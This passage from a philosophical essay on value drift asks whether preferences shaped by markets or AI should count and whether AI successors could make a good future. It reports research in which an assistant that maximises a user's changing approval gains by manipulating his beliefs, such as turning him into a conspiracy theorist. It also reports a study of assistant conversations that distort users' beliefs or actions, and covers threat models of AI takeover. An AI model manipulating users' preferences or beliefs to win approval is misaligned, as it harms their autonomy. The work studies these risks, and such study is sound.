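The fable of the fox and the grapes does not quite fit the contented descendants, because nobody keeps books or long friendships out of their reach. They are more like a fox that has eaten sweets since birth and finds grapes dull. Whether their preferences should count depends on which test we use.

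Under Elster's test, a want is suspect if it came from a process that fitted the person's wants to her options without her noticing. One symptom is that the want changes when her options widen. If the fox starts praising the grapes as soon as someone brings a ladder, he never really disliked them. The descendants lack this symptom, because they have had another option all along and do not take it. But their wants did come from a process that none of them noticed.

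Other philosophers care more about whether the person endorses the want. In 2009 Donald Bruckner defended many adaptive preferences, arguing that people can appraise them and find them worth having. A runner who loses the use of her legs may take up painting and come to love it. Discounting that love because she would never have painted otherwise would insult her. Many of the descendants would probably endorse their love of the games too, but they would appraise it by standards that the same market had helped to form.

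Nussbaum assesses people's lives by what they are able to do. She lists capabilities that everyone should have, including health, friendship, the use of imagination and practical reason, and some control over one's surroundings. Someone who is fasting is able to eat, unlike someone who is starving. By this test the descendants may be doing well, since they could read, argue and vote if they chose. They fail it only if they have lost these abilities through disuse, for instance if nobody can follow a long argument after two centuries of short games.

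Societies already discount some preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the examples of public health campaigns against smoking and medical rules that separate patients' autonomous choices from coerced ones. It also cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences at face value when unequal power has influenced them. But in each of these cases, people outside the influence can recognise it, as non-smokers can see what nicotine does to smokers. The descendants have no such outsiders among them, because they all grew up with the games.

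### The same objection to our own values

People today did not choose the origins of their values either. Natural selection gave us a taste for sugar and a special concern for our own children. Factories and railways helped to make punctuality a virtue, and advertisers taught people to give diamonds when they get engaged. The economist Robin Hanson stresses how much values have changed in this way. The objection can be put as a short argument:

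1. The descendants' wants do not count, because undirected optimisation produced them.
2. Undirected optimisation produced ours too.
3. So ours do not count either, and we have no standard by which to call the descendants' world a loss.

One reply is that a value's bad origin is only a reason to check the value. A child who learned arithmetic from an unreliable teacher can still find out whether her sums are right by counting. But people can check a value only against their other values and their experience. The descendants can do this too, and their lives may pass the check.

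Another reply is that the two processes favoured different values. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ruinous customs used to disappear along with the communities that practised them, so our values had to be compatible with raising children, cooperating and staying alive. A market in games depends only on the players' attention, so it could favour values that leave them helpless. This difference is a good reason to worry about the descendants' welfare, but a weaker reason to think our values have more authority than theirs, because the older process also favoured conquest and slavery wherever they were advantageous.

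The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a different kind of answer in an essay on C. S. Lewis, part of his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". Suppose people could rewrite their own values and considered making themselves love rocks and cruelty instead of joy and beauty. They could refuse because the world would lose joy and beauty, which they love. They would be using their present values to decide whether to keep those same values, but Carlsmith thinks this is not confused, since nobody can make the decision without relying on some of their values.

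If he is right, people today can object to the descendants' world without claiming that their own values have a purer history, and the descendants can object to ours on the same basis. The argument from origins therefore doesn't show that nothing is wrong with their world, but it does show that a critic needs to find fault with something besides the fact that no one chose their wants. She could criticise the descendants' lives, or how earlier people treated later ones.

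### Lewis on the power of earlier generations

C. S. Lewis feared that earlier generations could come to tyrannise later ones. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. As science advances, each generation gains more power over the next, until one learns to decide what all its descendants will value. Lewis called the few people who would decide this the conditioners. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have settled how they would use them.

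Parents have always tried to influence their children's values, and Lewis did not object. He thought a good teacher passes on a moral law that also binds the teacher. He called this law the Tao and believed that cultures everywhere had recognised it. Lewis compared a Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son so, to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If the father doesn't believe it but finds it useful for sons to be willing to die, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

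Undirected drift has no conditioners who decide what later people will want, just as it has no master who rules them. Each firm that sells games to the descendants does shape them to some extent for its own purposes, because it wants its players to keep playing, but none of the firms decided what people would be like after two centuries.

Carlsmith thinks Lewis saw tyranny in too many places, even where someone does decide what later people will value. He imagines a boulder that is about to roll onto a button and create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You can divert it onto another button to create Bob instead, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to be alive. Creating Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house and rewriting her brain while she sleeps. Alice would object to that, but Bob has no earlier values for you to violate. Parfit pointed out that large social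 changes also change who is born, so most influence on distant generations resembles creating Bob.

Bob isn't unfree just because someone foresaw what he would want, either. If you learned that a powerful being had created you because you would pursue exactly the goals you have now, you could still leave your job tomorrow and join a circus, just as you could before. Carlsmith concludes that a person is equally free whether another agent or blind nature produced her values. Like everyone else, the contented descendants act on the wants they have. Carlsmith's conclusion therefore counts against the suspicion that they were never really in control because a market had shaped those wants.

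But a future isn't acceptable just because the people in it are free in this sense and glad to exist. Carlsmith considers a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Bob's defence would apply to every copy, yet the dictator still seems to be a tyrant. Undirected drift has no such dictator, though a market could also fill a world with people who suit it.

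Drift changes living people too. A woman may start playing the games at 20 and have lost interest in everything else by 40. For people who already exist, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether they agree to the influence, understand what they are getting into and can leave. He also cares about the method, and is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments but not by adjusting his neurons. People who start playing the games at 20 have a poor understanding of what they are getting into, because they don't know what they will want twenty years later.

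None of these safeguards works well for children. A parent who teaches a toddler to share cannot check whether the child approves of sharing, because there may be no answer yet. Carlsmith describes a young child as partly a formed agent and partly clay, and thinks adults remain clay to some extent. This is also a problem for the standard of informed reflection, because if a person's values are still forming, what she would want after reflection may depend on who guides it.

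People who fear becoming tyrants could try to leave future values to chance and nature. Carlsmith sees some merit in this, since nature doesn't dominate anyone. But nature has also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps, and anyone who steps back leaves more influence to those who don't. He therefore sees no general reason to prefer values that nobody intended. On this view, the fact that nobody intended a drift in values doesn't make it good or bad.

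### What an assistant should aim at

An AI assistant that learns what a person wants may also change what she wants, so its designers need to decide which of her preferences it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues formulated this choice as a mathematical problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

They started from a standard model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward that scores each step. A machine looks for the way of acting that earns the highest total. Carroll and colleagues added the person's state of mind, written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change θ as well as the world, and each θ scores the same events differently:

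total = R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(last step)

The sum has no definite value until someone decides which θ should score each step.

Their main example is Bob (not Carlsmith's Bob), whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each one at +100. If the assistant adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total is back to zero after two steps and positive after three. By that measure, the best plan over three or more steps is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

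Having Bob score everything at the end doesn't help, because by then he approves of what happened. Scoring every step by his original preferences makes the assistant leave the original Bob alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learned his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he ever changes his mind.

An assistant that serves someone's original preferences can also make that person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he now scores every day at −10.

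They compared eight objectives in all:

| Whose scores the assistant counts | How this can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | It can trap her in old preferences, or in a life she has come to hate |
| Those she would have had without the assistant | It can't help her improve on those preferences, and may still influence her badly |
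| Hers at each moment, with a ban on changing how her preferences would have developed | There may be almost nothing it is allowed to do |
| Hers at the next moment only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay, and it can't plan |
| Those of one chosen state of mind, such as hers after ideal reflection | Someone has to choose, and it may still push her away from that state |
| Those of every state of mind she could reach, all of which must rate the plan at least as good as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

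The three standards for drift appear in this table. Present preferences correspond to the person's scores at the start, and the descendants' own preferences correspond to her scores at each moment or at the end. Informed reflection corresponds to one chosen state of mind. Carroll and colleagues liken recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time to an assistant that counts the scores at each moment. They liken the usual training of chatbots, in which people rate finished answers, to an assistant that counts the scores at the end.

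They also proved a result for a simple case in which a person can have only two states of mind and can't return to the original one. If her long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an assistant that counts her score at each moment and plans far enough ahead will always change her. Even a small advantage is enough, because over time it adds up to more than any loss from making the change.

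The last objective in the table is the most cautious. In the 12-step example, it would block the move to 60, because the first generation would rate it worse than staying at 0. It would also block the abolition of slavery, because the slaveholders' scores count too. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a neat solution. They take some comfort in how people manage to help friends whose wants are changing, even though nobody has a complete theory of how to do it.

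They suggest that the model could be extended to the changing preferences of a whole society, but undirected drift would make this difficult. Several of the objectives compare the assistant's plan with what would happen if it did nothing, and in a market, the drift may be what happens when nobody acts.

Later work has looked at whole populations. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, simulated 1,000 people whose surroundings kept changing, each with a personal AI assistant. A person's values move towards those that suit her surroundings, but her assistant pulls them back towards its picture of her, which is always slightly out of date. For one person in steadily changing surroundings, they derived how far her values fall behind:

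lag = speed of change × (a + u) / (u × l)

Here a is the strength of the assistant's pull, u is how quickly it updates its picture of her, and l is how quickly she learns from her surroundings. With the usual settings of u = 0.1 and l = 0.05, a person whose assistant has no pull is 20 steps behind. She is 40 steps behind if a is 0.1 and 120 if it is 0.5. After a large sudden change, the simulated people whose assistants had a strong pull stayed stuck in their old values. They kept using the assistants because each one still agreed with its user.

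This is another form of the fixed limit from the 12-step example, and Tomašev and colleagues emphasise its dangers. They recommend assistants that adapt as people's values change. However, they measure success in their model by how well a person's values fit her surroundings, so a player who held out against the games while everyone else adapted would count as a failure. They acknowledge that resisting a social process can be a moral duty, and they do not claim that fitting in is always good. The simulation shows that a strong anchor slows change, but not which changes people should want to slow.

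### Approval in real conversations

People's ratings of real AI assistants give some evidence of whether people notice influence they might later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two of the others co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

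On one definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, she might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her into thinking the forest is scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she really cares more about the forest. Or it could write a public comment for her that misstates her view.

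A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated this potential in the rest, from none to severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe potential for distortion was rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For instance, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that the government was stalking him. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer still. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software. If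 there were 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 percent would mean 76,000 cases.

Sharma and colleagues studied how people rated such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average in interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and also in those where users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users appeared to have acted against their values, as they often indicated by saying they regretted it. Some had sent messages that the assistant wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me".

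This fits the pattern in the 12-step example, in which people approve of a change partly because it has altered how they judge. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to mark down the conversation that persuaded her. But people may instead rate such conversations highly because they like agreement or want to hand over a hard decision. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

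Developers could make the problem worse by training assistants to win approval. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. They used a model trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each prompt. The chosen responses were about as disempowering as ordinary ones.

The study also covers only one company's assistant and looks at conversations one at a time, so it can't follow a person over months. The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048 percent of conversations, and actions in 0.018 percent. They think these figures are probably too low, because people who come to regret something often don't return to tell the assistant. Potential for disempowerment became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers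 can't tell from the data whether new models, new users or greater openness about personal problems caused the rise.

Sharma and colleagues also distinguish being disempowered from living in a world that does not match one's values. Someone who values lasting friendships may understand her situation, make every effort to keep her friends, and still lose them because they move away. Her world then doesn't match her values, but in their sense she is not disempowered. The woman of seventy who sees clearly how her society has changed, and dislikes it, is not disempowered either, as long as she still acts on her own values.

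Their definition is harder to apply to the contented descendants, who know what their world is like and act on what they care about. Whether they are disempowered depends on whether their value judgements are authentically their own. For someone who started playing at 20, we can compare what she valued before with what she values now. Her great-grandchildren never had any other values, so there is no earlier self whose judgements the games could have distorted.

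## The argument that little of value survives without human values

Someone who finds no victim in a drifted world, and no fault in how its people came by their wants, may still object to what that world lacks. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless whatever shapes it has inherited human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise their morals. The argument runs as follows:

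1. What people value has many parts.
2. Losing just one part can remove nearly all of a future's worth.
3. A future optimised for something else will lose at least one part.
4. So a future optimised for something else will be nearly worthless.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is boredom. He imagined a mind that shares almost every human value but doesn't mind repetition. It works out the best experience it can have and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach. Nobody suffers, and each replay might be better than the best evening of your life, but nothing new ever happens. Yudkowsky thought that leaving out boredom alone would be enough to make this future worthless.

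He also described a mind that values the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either, much like someone in Nozick's experience machine. Another mind he described values everything except experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

Yudkowsky argued that intelligence need not prevent these mistakes, though many people expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to get bored eventually. He described human boredom as only one solution to a problem every learner faces: when to try new things and when to stick with what works. A traveller who is spending a month in a town and cares only about eating well should try a different restaurant each night for a week or so, then go back to the best one every night. Nearly any goal requires some exploration, but few require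 enjoying novelty for its own sake. The repetitive mind also would not realise that its goals were wrong, because it would judge them by those same goals.

The third premise rests on Yudkowsky's claim that valuable things come to exist because something that values them works to produce them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about unmeasured goods gives this some support, at least where all the goods compete for the same resources.

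### Adding the parts or multiplying them

Even if a future does lose some part of what people value, the size of the loss depends on how the parts combine. Suppose there are ten parts, such as joy, friendship, knowledge and variety, and each can be present to any degree from 0 to 100 percent. Here is what remains of the total value under four rules:

| How the parts combine | Every part at 90 percent | One part gone, the rest intact |
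|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 35 percent | Nothing |
| Add them up, with equal weight | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Multiply them and take the tenth root | 90 percent | Nothing |
| Multiply one essential part by the average of the other nine | 81 percent | Nothing if the essential part is gone, otherwise 89 percent |

Someone who adds up the parts of value can accept that a drifted future will lose one of them and still expect that future to be very good. Multiplying the parts makes the future look much worse for two separate reasons. Small shortfalls compound, and the complete loss of any one part reduces the total to zero. Taking the tenth root of the product removes the compounding, but a complete loss still reduces the total to zero.

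Yudkowsky wrote that losing some single elements of human values would destroy all value, while losing others would not. This is closest to the rule with an essential part. Consciousness is a plausible candidate for that part. Humour is less plausible, because a world without jokes would be sadder than ours but hardly worthless.

This leaves a gap in the argument, since a future could lose a part without losing an essential one. If two of the ten parts are essential, a future that loses one part at random has only a 20 percent chance of losing an essential one, while a future that loses five at random has a 78 percent chance of losing at least one. The argument is therefore much stronger against successors who share little with us than against those who share almost everything.

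In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill defend something close to the multiplying rule. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. Their example has six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is 0.02 because one factor is close to zero.

They also consider a case where five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The product averages about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and fewer than 2 percent of futures reach half that score. If we average the factors instead of multiplying them, about 69 percent of futures reach half the 99.9th-percentile score.

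To show why multiplying might be right, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone with severe depression whose life is going well in every other respect. Her well-being may be closer to an ordinary person's than to that of the luckiest people alive. This is good evidence that one failure can make a life much worse. But if her score for mental health were close to zero, strict multiplication would imply that her life is nearly worthless, which few people would say.

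### Falling short of the best

Yudkowsky warned of futures that contain almost nothing good. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures with the best one that humanity could feasibly achieve. They call a future a eutopia if it has at least 90 percent of the best future's value, and mostly great if it has at least half. They define these percentages with gambles. A future has less than half the value of the best one if getting it for certain would be worse than a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

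By this standard, even a wonderful future can fall far short. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free, extremely happy and able to choose among many cultures. War has ended and nature has recovered. But if value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

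A society could also make mistakes that its members never notice. It might own digital minds as property without realising that they have moral claims. It might devote itself to bliss when friendship and knowledge matter more, or to friendship and knowledge when only pleasure matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that everyone is satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". If the contented descendants' lives are as empty as present people think, they too would be satisfied with mediocre circumstances, although nobody engineered their preferences.

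Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes near the best. A view can be fussy even if it puts a ceiling on how good a future can be. Suppose one star's worth of happy people is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and that equal amounts of misery count just as heavily on a separate scale. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars could then lose half its value because of misery around just one of them. They find some easygoing views, on which the value humanity can add has a low ceiling and goods can cancel out bads before the ceiling applies, but they think these views have serious problems.

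A narrow target may not be hard to hit if people aim at it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that people might come to agree on what is right, or strike bargains that give holders of most moral views most of what they want. They also allow that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it. Their argument doesn't require the people of the best future to resemble us or share our present opinions.

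It also gives us a reason not to keep our present values unchanged. The dangers they list include drifting away from human values into worthlessness, but also preserving the values of the early twenty-first century and missing the moral progress that longer reflection would bring. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that treated some great wrong, such as slavery, as normal. If ours does too, a future that matched our preferences perfectly could be a moral catastrophe.

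The two versions of the argument therefore reach different conclusions. If machines turn everything into paperclips, nobody is left to enjoy anything, and the future is worthless on any scale that values only good lives. But a future can have a ten-thousandth of the value of the best one and still be full of happy people. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one of the series' authors, apparently Moorhouse, cautions against thinking of such futures as barren. Our own world, even without its harms, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

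Proof that drift would lose most of the best possible value would not show that it leads to a world with almost nothing of value. Almost every future that people now hope for would also miss most of the best possible value.

### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

The argument is most convincing about the empty economy. If its machines experience nothing, no amount of intelligence, trade or discovery seems to make up for the loss. Yudkowsky wrote that a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be". Some illusionists, philosophers who think that consciousness as we ordinarily conceive of it doesn't exist, doubt that it matters as much as Yudkowsky thinks. But most theories of well-being give little reason to value a world in which nobody feels anything.

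It therefore matters whether AI successors would have experiences, and nobody knows. Scientists have no agreed theory of what makes a brain conscious and no accepted test for experience in a machine. A machine's reports about itself are weak evidence if it learned to talk from human writing, because it could describe joy convincingly whether or not it had ever felt any.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. *Losing the Future*, an online supplement, describes what they fear would come afterwards. Ten thousand years from now, machines would be collecting the energy of every star within ten thousand light years, and nobody would be happy about it.

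Their best guess is that efficient thinking does not require consciousness. The chess computer Deep Blue chose its moves by estimating its chance of winning, and giving it pleasure and pain would not have made it play better. They add that researchers usually find more ways to do a mental task as they learn more about how it works. In the 2000s, some enthusiasts insisted that the only realistic way to build AI was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron, but this turned out to be wrong.

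If thinking doesn't require experience, experience will last only where some agent wants it to. An AI system that started without experience would probably have no reason to add it. A system that started with it might remove it if it served none of the system's goals, much as Bostrom's uploads outsourced their thinking. So even if the first AI successors were conscious, the empty economy could still come later.

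Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 percent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences even lower. They stress that these are guesses. They also think pleasure and consciousness might arise more easily than humour, because both could be simple solutions to problems that many kinds of mind face.

The example of Deep Blue supports their guess only weakly, because it did one narrow task and so tells us little about a mind that has to learn new tasks, plan for years and keep track of its own thoughts. Perhaps the best way to do all of that involves experience. The example of human beings doesn't settle the matter either, because we don't know which features of our brains produce our experiences. Someone deciding whether to hand the future to machines would therefore take a large risk either way,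 because the machines might feel nothing, or they might feel a great deal and deserve protection.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a good future needs more than consciousness. They imagine galaxies filled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much of it as possible forever, and call this an incomprehensible tragedy compared with the richer future that could have existed. A hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible would call it close to perfect. So whether a lack of variety would destroy most of a future's value depends on the dispute about well-being, which their argument doesn't resolve.

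### Weird minds having fun

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares responds to the common view that this argument is prejudice in favour of human beings. If the future were full of artificial or alien minds "having their own sort of fun in weird ways", he would count that as a win, even if he could hardly understand them. He fears that AI systems will create a future with no fun or wonder of any kind.

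Soares distinguishes his personal tastes from his wishes for others. He prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, but he doesn't mind if the future contains no vanilla. He also wants everyone to have ice cream that they enjoy, and alien minds to get the satisfactions that suit them. He wants AI systems to share these broader wishes, which he calls cosmopolitan because they extend to every kind of mind. But he points out that some minds don't have such wishes. A person may look fondly on an ant queen and hope that she gets what she wants, but this doesn't make her wish the person well.

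Soares thinks that critics who ask why AI should have our values instead of some others are often relying on a human value without noticing it, because they imagine that whatever replaces us will have projects worth admiring. *Cosmopolitan value*, an entry on the website Arbital, says that both sides would welcome a strange civilisation full of minds that enjoy their lives, and that both would be horrified by a universe of paperclips. It describes their dispute as one of prediction, about which of these an AI system with arbitrary goals would produce.

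*Losing the Future* takes the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares don't much care whether the people of the distant future have two eyes or five, but they want them to care about one another and live full lives. Robin Hanson's review of their book quotes them as saying that a machine could feel joy and marvel at the universe if people carefully built it to.

One commenter on Soares's post asked why his own narrow, selfish wishes should matter less than his broad ones. If they matter equally, a future without human beings could be a loss however much fun its inhabitants have. But that would be a separate objection to drift, and Soares doesn't rely on it.

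Another commenter doubted that AI systems would be so indifferent to people. Human beings care at least a little about weak creatures that can do nothing for them, and an AI system might do the same. Even if it cared very little, it might leave people a trillionth of the universe's resources to use as they liked, which could be plenty for them. Soares replied that helping very different creatures without ruining them takes a particular kind of care, and that even well-meaning humans would find it hard.

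### Whether any change would be fatal

Hanson (2025) argues in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that this reasoning proves too much. He finds two main claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The first is that nobody can tell from a mind's training what it will want once it has far more power. For example, evolution gave people a taste for sweet food, but few observers would have predicted that people would invent sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. The second is that happy or valuable states of mind are rare, so any particular process of training or selection is unlikely to produce them.

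Hanson points out that neither claim is specific to AI. Culture and natural selection will change our human descendants too, and we can't predict what they will want. The same reasoning would imply that those descendants will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker than themselves, which Hanson considers absurd.

Some people he spoke to replied that AI could change faster than human descendants would. He answered that culture can also change values quickly, and that he sees no reason to care about clock time rather than how much happens to the creatures concerned. Others said that human wants are less flexible than those of AI systems, but he thinks culture makes humans quite flexible too.

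Hanson also doubts the claims themselves. He thinks that joy is probably common among minds, that we can infer something about what a mind will want from its history, and that people may have a long time to reward good behaviour and correct bad behaviour in AI systems.

Readers of the review's repost on the EA Forum continued the dispute about prediction. Falk Lieder argued that the taste for sucralose was predictable, because animals evolve rough detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, and we should expect new products to set those detectors off. Erich Grunewald replied that this doesn't explain peacocks' tails, poetry, chess or monasticism. If he is right, we might predict that trained minds will want some unexpected things without being able to predict which.

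Another reader quoted a comparison by Maarten Boudry that supports Hanson's hope of lasting influence. Breeders made dogs friendly by controlling which ones reproduced, and people still decide which AI systems companies develop and release. This is reassuring only while people keep that control, so it is less reassuring about a drift in which they gradually lose it.

Hanson's objection succeeds against anyone who thinks unpredictable change is enough to destroy value. But Yudkowsky's argument also requires the change to remove something essential. Someone who grows up in a very different culture may have a different religion, diet and idea of honour, but she still feels pain, gets tired of repetition and wants friends, because she has a human brain. An AI system might have none of these traits.

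Our descendants may not always have human brains. If they redesign their own minds for centuries under competitive pressure, they could lose the things that Yudkowsky fears AI systems would never have. So we can't tell whether a future will be good just from whether its inhabitants are machines or descended from humans.

### Other people's values

Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) develops the thought that if small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, other humans are a danger too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in an experience machine. If Yudkowsky is right that such futures have little value, these friends are as dangerous to Carlsmith as a paperclip-maximizing AI.

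Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a general argument for fragility is an extreme form of Goodhart's law. Two standards can rank ordinary cases the same way but unusual ones differently. Among ordinary desserts, for instance, children may usually prefer the sweeter one, but the sweetest dessert possible would be inedible. A powerful optimiser searches through so many possibilities that it finds the cases where the rankings differ. The option that scores highest on a slightly wrong standard may then be no better by the right standard than one picked at random.

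Human moralities can also agree about ordinary cases but diverge at extremes. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observes that under nearly every moral system, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Taking one system to its extreme would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while taking another to its extreme would mean having everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Utilitarians who want to maximize bliss have a lot in common with those who only want to prevent suffering, but the first group's perfect future might be full of happy minds and the second group's might be empty.

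The same reasoning can apply to one person over time. Carlsmith notes that a person's values may shift slightly when she reads a book or falls in love. If any difference in values is fatal, she can't trust even her future self to rule the universe, only the person she is now.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would create a future far better than paperclips if they had the power to. One way to avoid the conclusion is to assume that all humans would agree after enough reflection, but he calls this a convenient assumption that nobody has properly defended. Another is to deny that value is so fragile. He cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples involve very particular kinds of small difference. Removing boredom completely is a drastic change, but a mind that got bored 10 percent less easily than we do would presumably just enjoy each thing for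 a little longer.

These replies present a dilemma for people who think value is fragile. If tiny differences in values are enough to ruin the future, then nearly all human beings would ruin it by one another's standards, and there is nothing special about human values to protect. If only large differences would ruin it, then some AI systems that learned from human examples might be close enough to us to create a good future, even if they want things that surprise us.

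People already live alongside others whose values differ from theirs, mainly because nobody has the power to remake everything. Carlsmith therefore suggests that much of what looks like a problem about values is really about the balance of power. Almost anyone's ideals would be frightening if that person could rearrange every galaxy to fit them. He warns, however, that dividing power is not enough, because somebody with enough power to protect good things also has to care about them. There may be nothing good in a world of competing machines whose goals are to make staples, thumbtacks and paperclips, even though no single machine rules it.

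### Hard optimisation and loose competition

Yudkowsky mostly had in mind a single powerful system with fixed goals. Undirected drift differs because markets and cultures contain many competitors, none of which sets the standard for everything. Some of what people value might survive because it is useful, which Bostrom thought was why jokes and displays of skill had survived. Some might also survive because one group protects what another neglects.

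A process not guided by human values can still produce things people value. Natural selection favoured whatever helped genes to spread, and the results included curiosity, friendship and music. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that people became considerate because they evolved among others whose help they needed, and that training AI systems to cooperate might have a similar effect.

Yudkowsky replies in part by pointing to evolution's "morally miraculous stupidity". Evolution gave creatures rough drives that usually spread their genes, rather than the ability to calculate how to spread them, and people came to value the objects of those drives for their own sake. A more capable optimiser would rely less on such indirect drives. We also judge the values evolution gave us by those same values, so our admiration for them is poor evidence that other blind processes would do as well.

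The outcome of drift therefore depends on how thorough the competition is. If it leaves competitors with resources to spare, much that is good may survive by accident or because somebody cares enough to support it. If it removes everything that doesn't help its owner to grow, joy and friendship will last only where they happen to be useful. Even the good things that survive may not survive together. A world could contain both pleasure and knowledge but in different beings, so that nobody has a life that combines them.

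### Strangeness as a sign

According to the fragility argument, if a world has drifted far from human values, that is some evidence that it has lost joy, variety or consciousness, and this loss is what would make it bad. The evidence is stronger the harder something has optimised for other ends. On this view, a world that still has all three is no worse for being strange.

Yudkowsky's list of what he hopes for in the future supports this reading. He wants there to be sentient beings whose experiences are enjoyable, varied and connected to something real, and who learn, discover and choose freely. The empty economy has none of this. People in the caretaker world have nearly all of it, though they can't choose how their society works. The contented descendants are conscious and enjoy themselves, but they discover little and have few lasting attachments. How bad that is depends on whether the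 value of a future is the product of these goods or their sum.

The strange heirs can have everything on the list, even if their art and loyalties may mean nothing to us, as long as they have experiences, enjoy them and do not spend eternity repeating a single one. Yudkowsky and Soares would think it very unlikely that such heirs would arise if people stopped caring where the future was going. That gives people a reason to keep control of the future, since losing control would probably mean losing good futures too, but no reason to think less of the heirs if they do arise.

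On this view, good lives need not come from human beings. Soares hopes that distant aliens are doing something fun with their own part of the universe, even though they would have inherited nothing from us.

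## The argument that human things should last even if something good would replace them

Someone who accepts that the strange heirs' world could be as good as ours might still regret it if human families, languages and music ended to make room for the heirs. They may regret the loss of particular valuable things that nothing later can bring back.

### Keeping a thing when something better could take its place

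G. A. Cohen (2011) gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Rescuing conservatism*. He defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. If a museum could melt down a fine bronze statue and use the metal to cast a slightly finer one, someone who cares only about the amount of beauty in the world should agree. Cohen thought she would be treating the old statue as a mere container for beauty, when the statue itself deserved her care.

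The view he opposed has startling consequences. Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that classical utilitarians could be obliged to end one person's worthwhile life to create another. People who follow Moore in wanting as much good of every kind as possible seem committed to ending loving friendships whenever slightly better ones would result.

Applied to the strange heirs, the argument runs as follows:

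1. Humanity and many of the things people have made are valuable for their own sake.
2. If something is valuable for its own sake, there is reason to keep it, even when something somewhat better could replace it.
3. If the strange heirs take over, many of these things will end.
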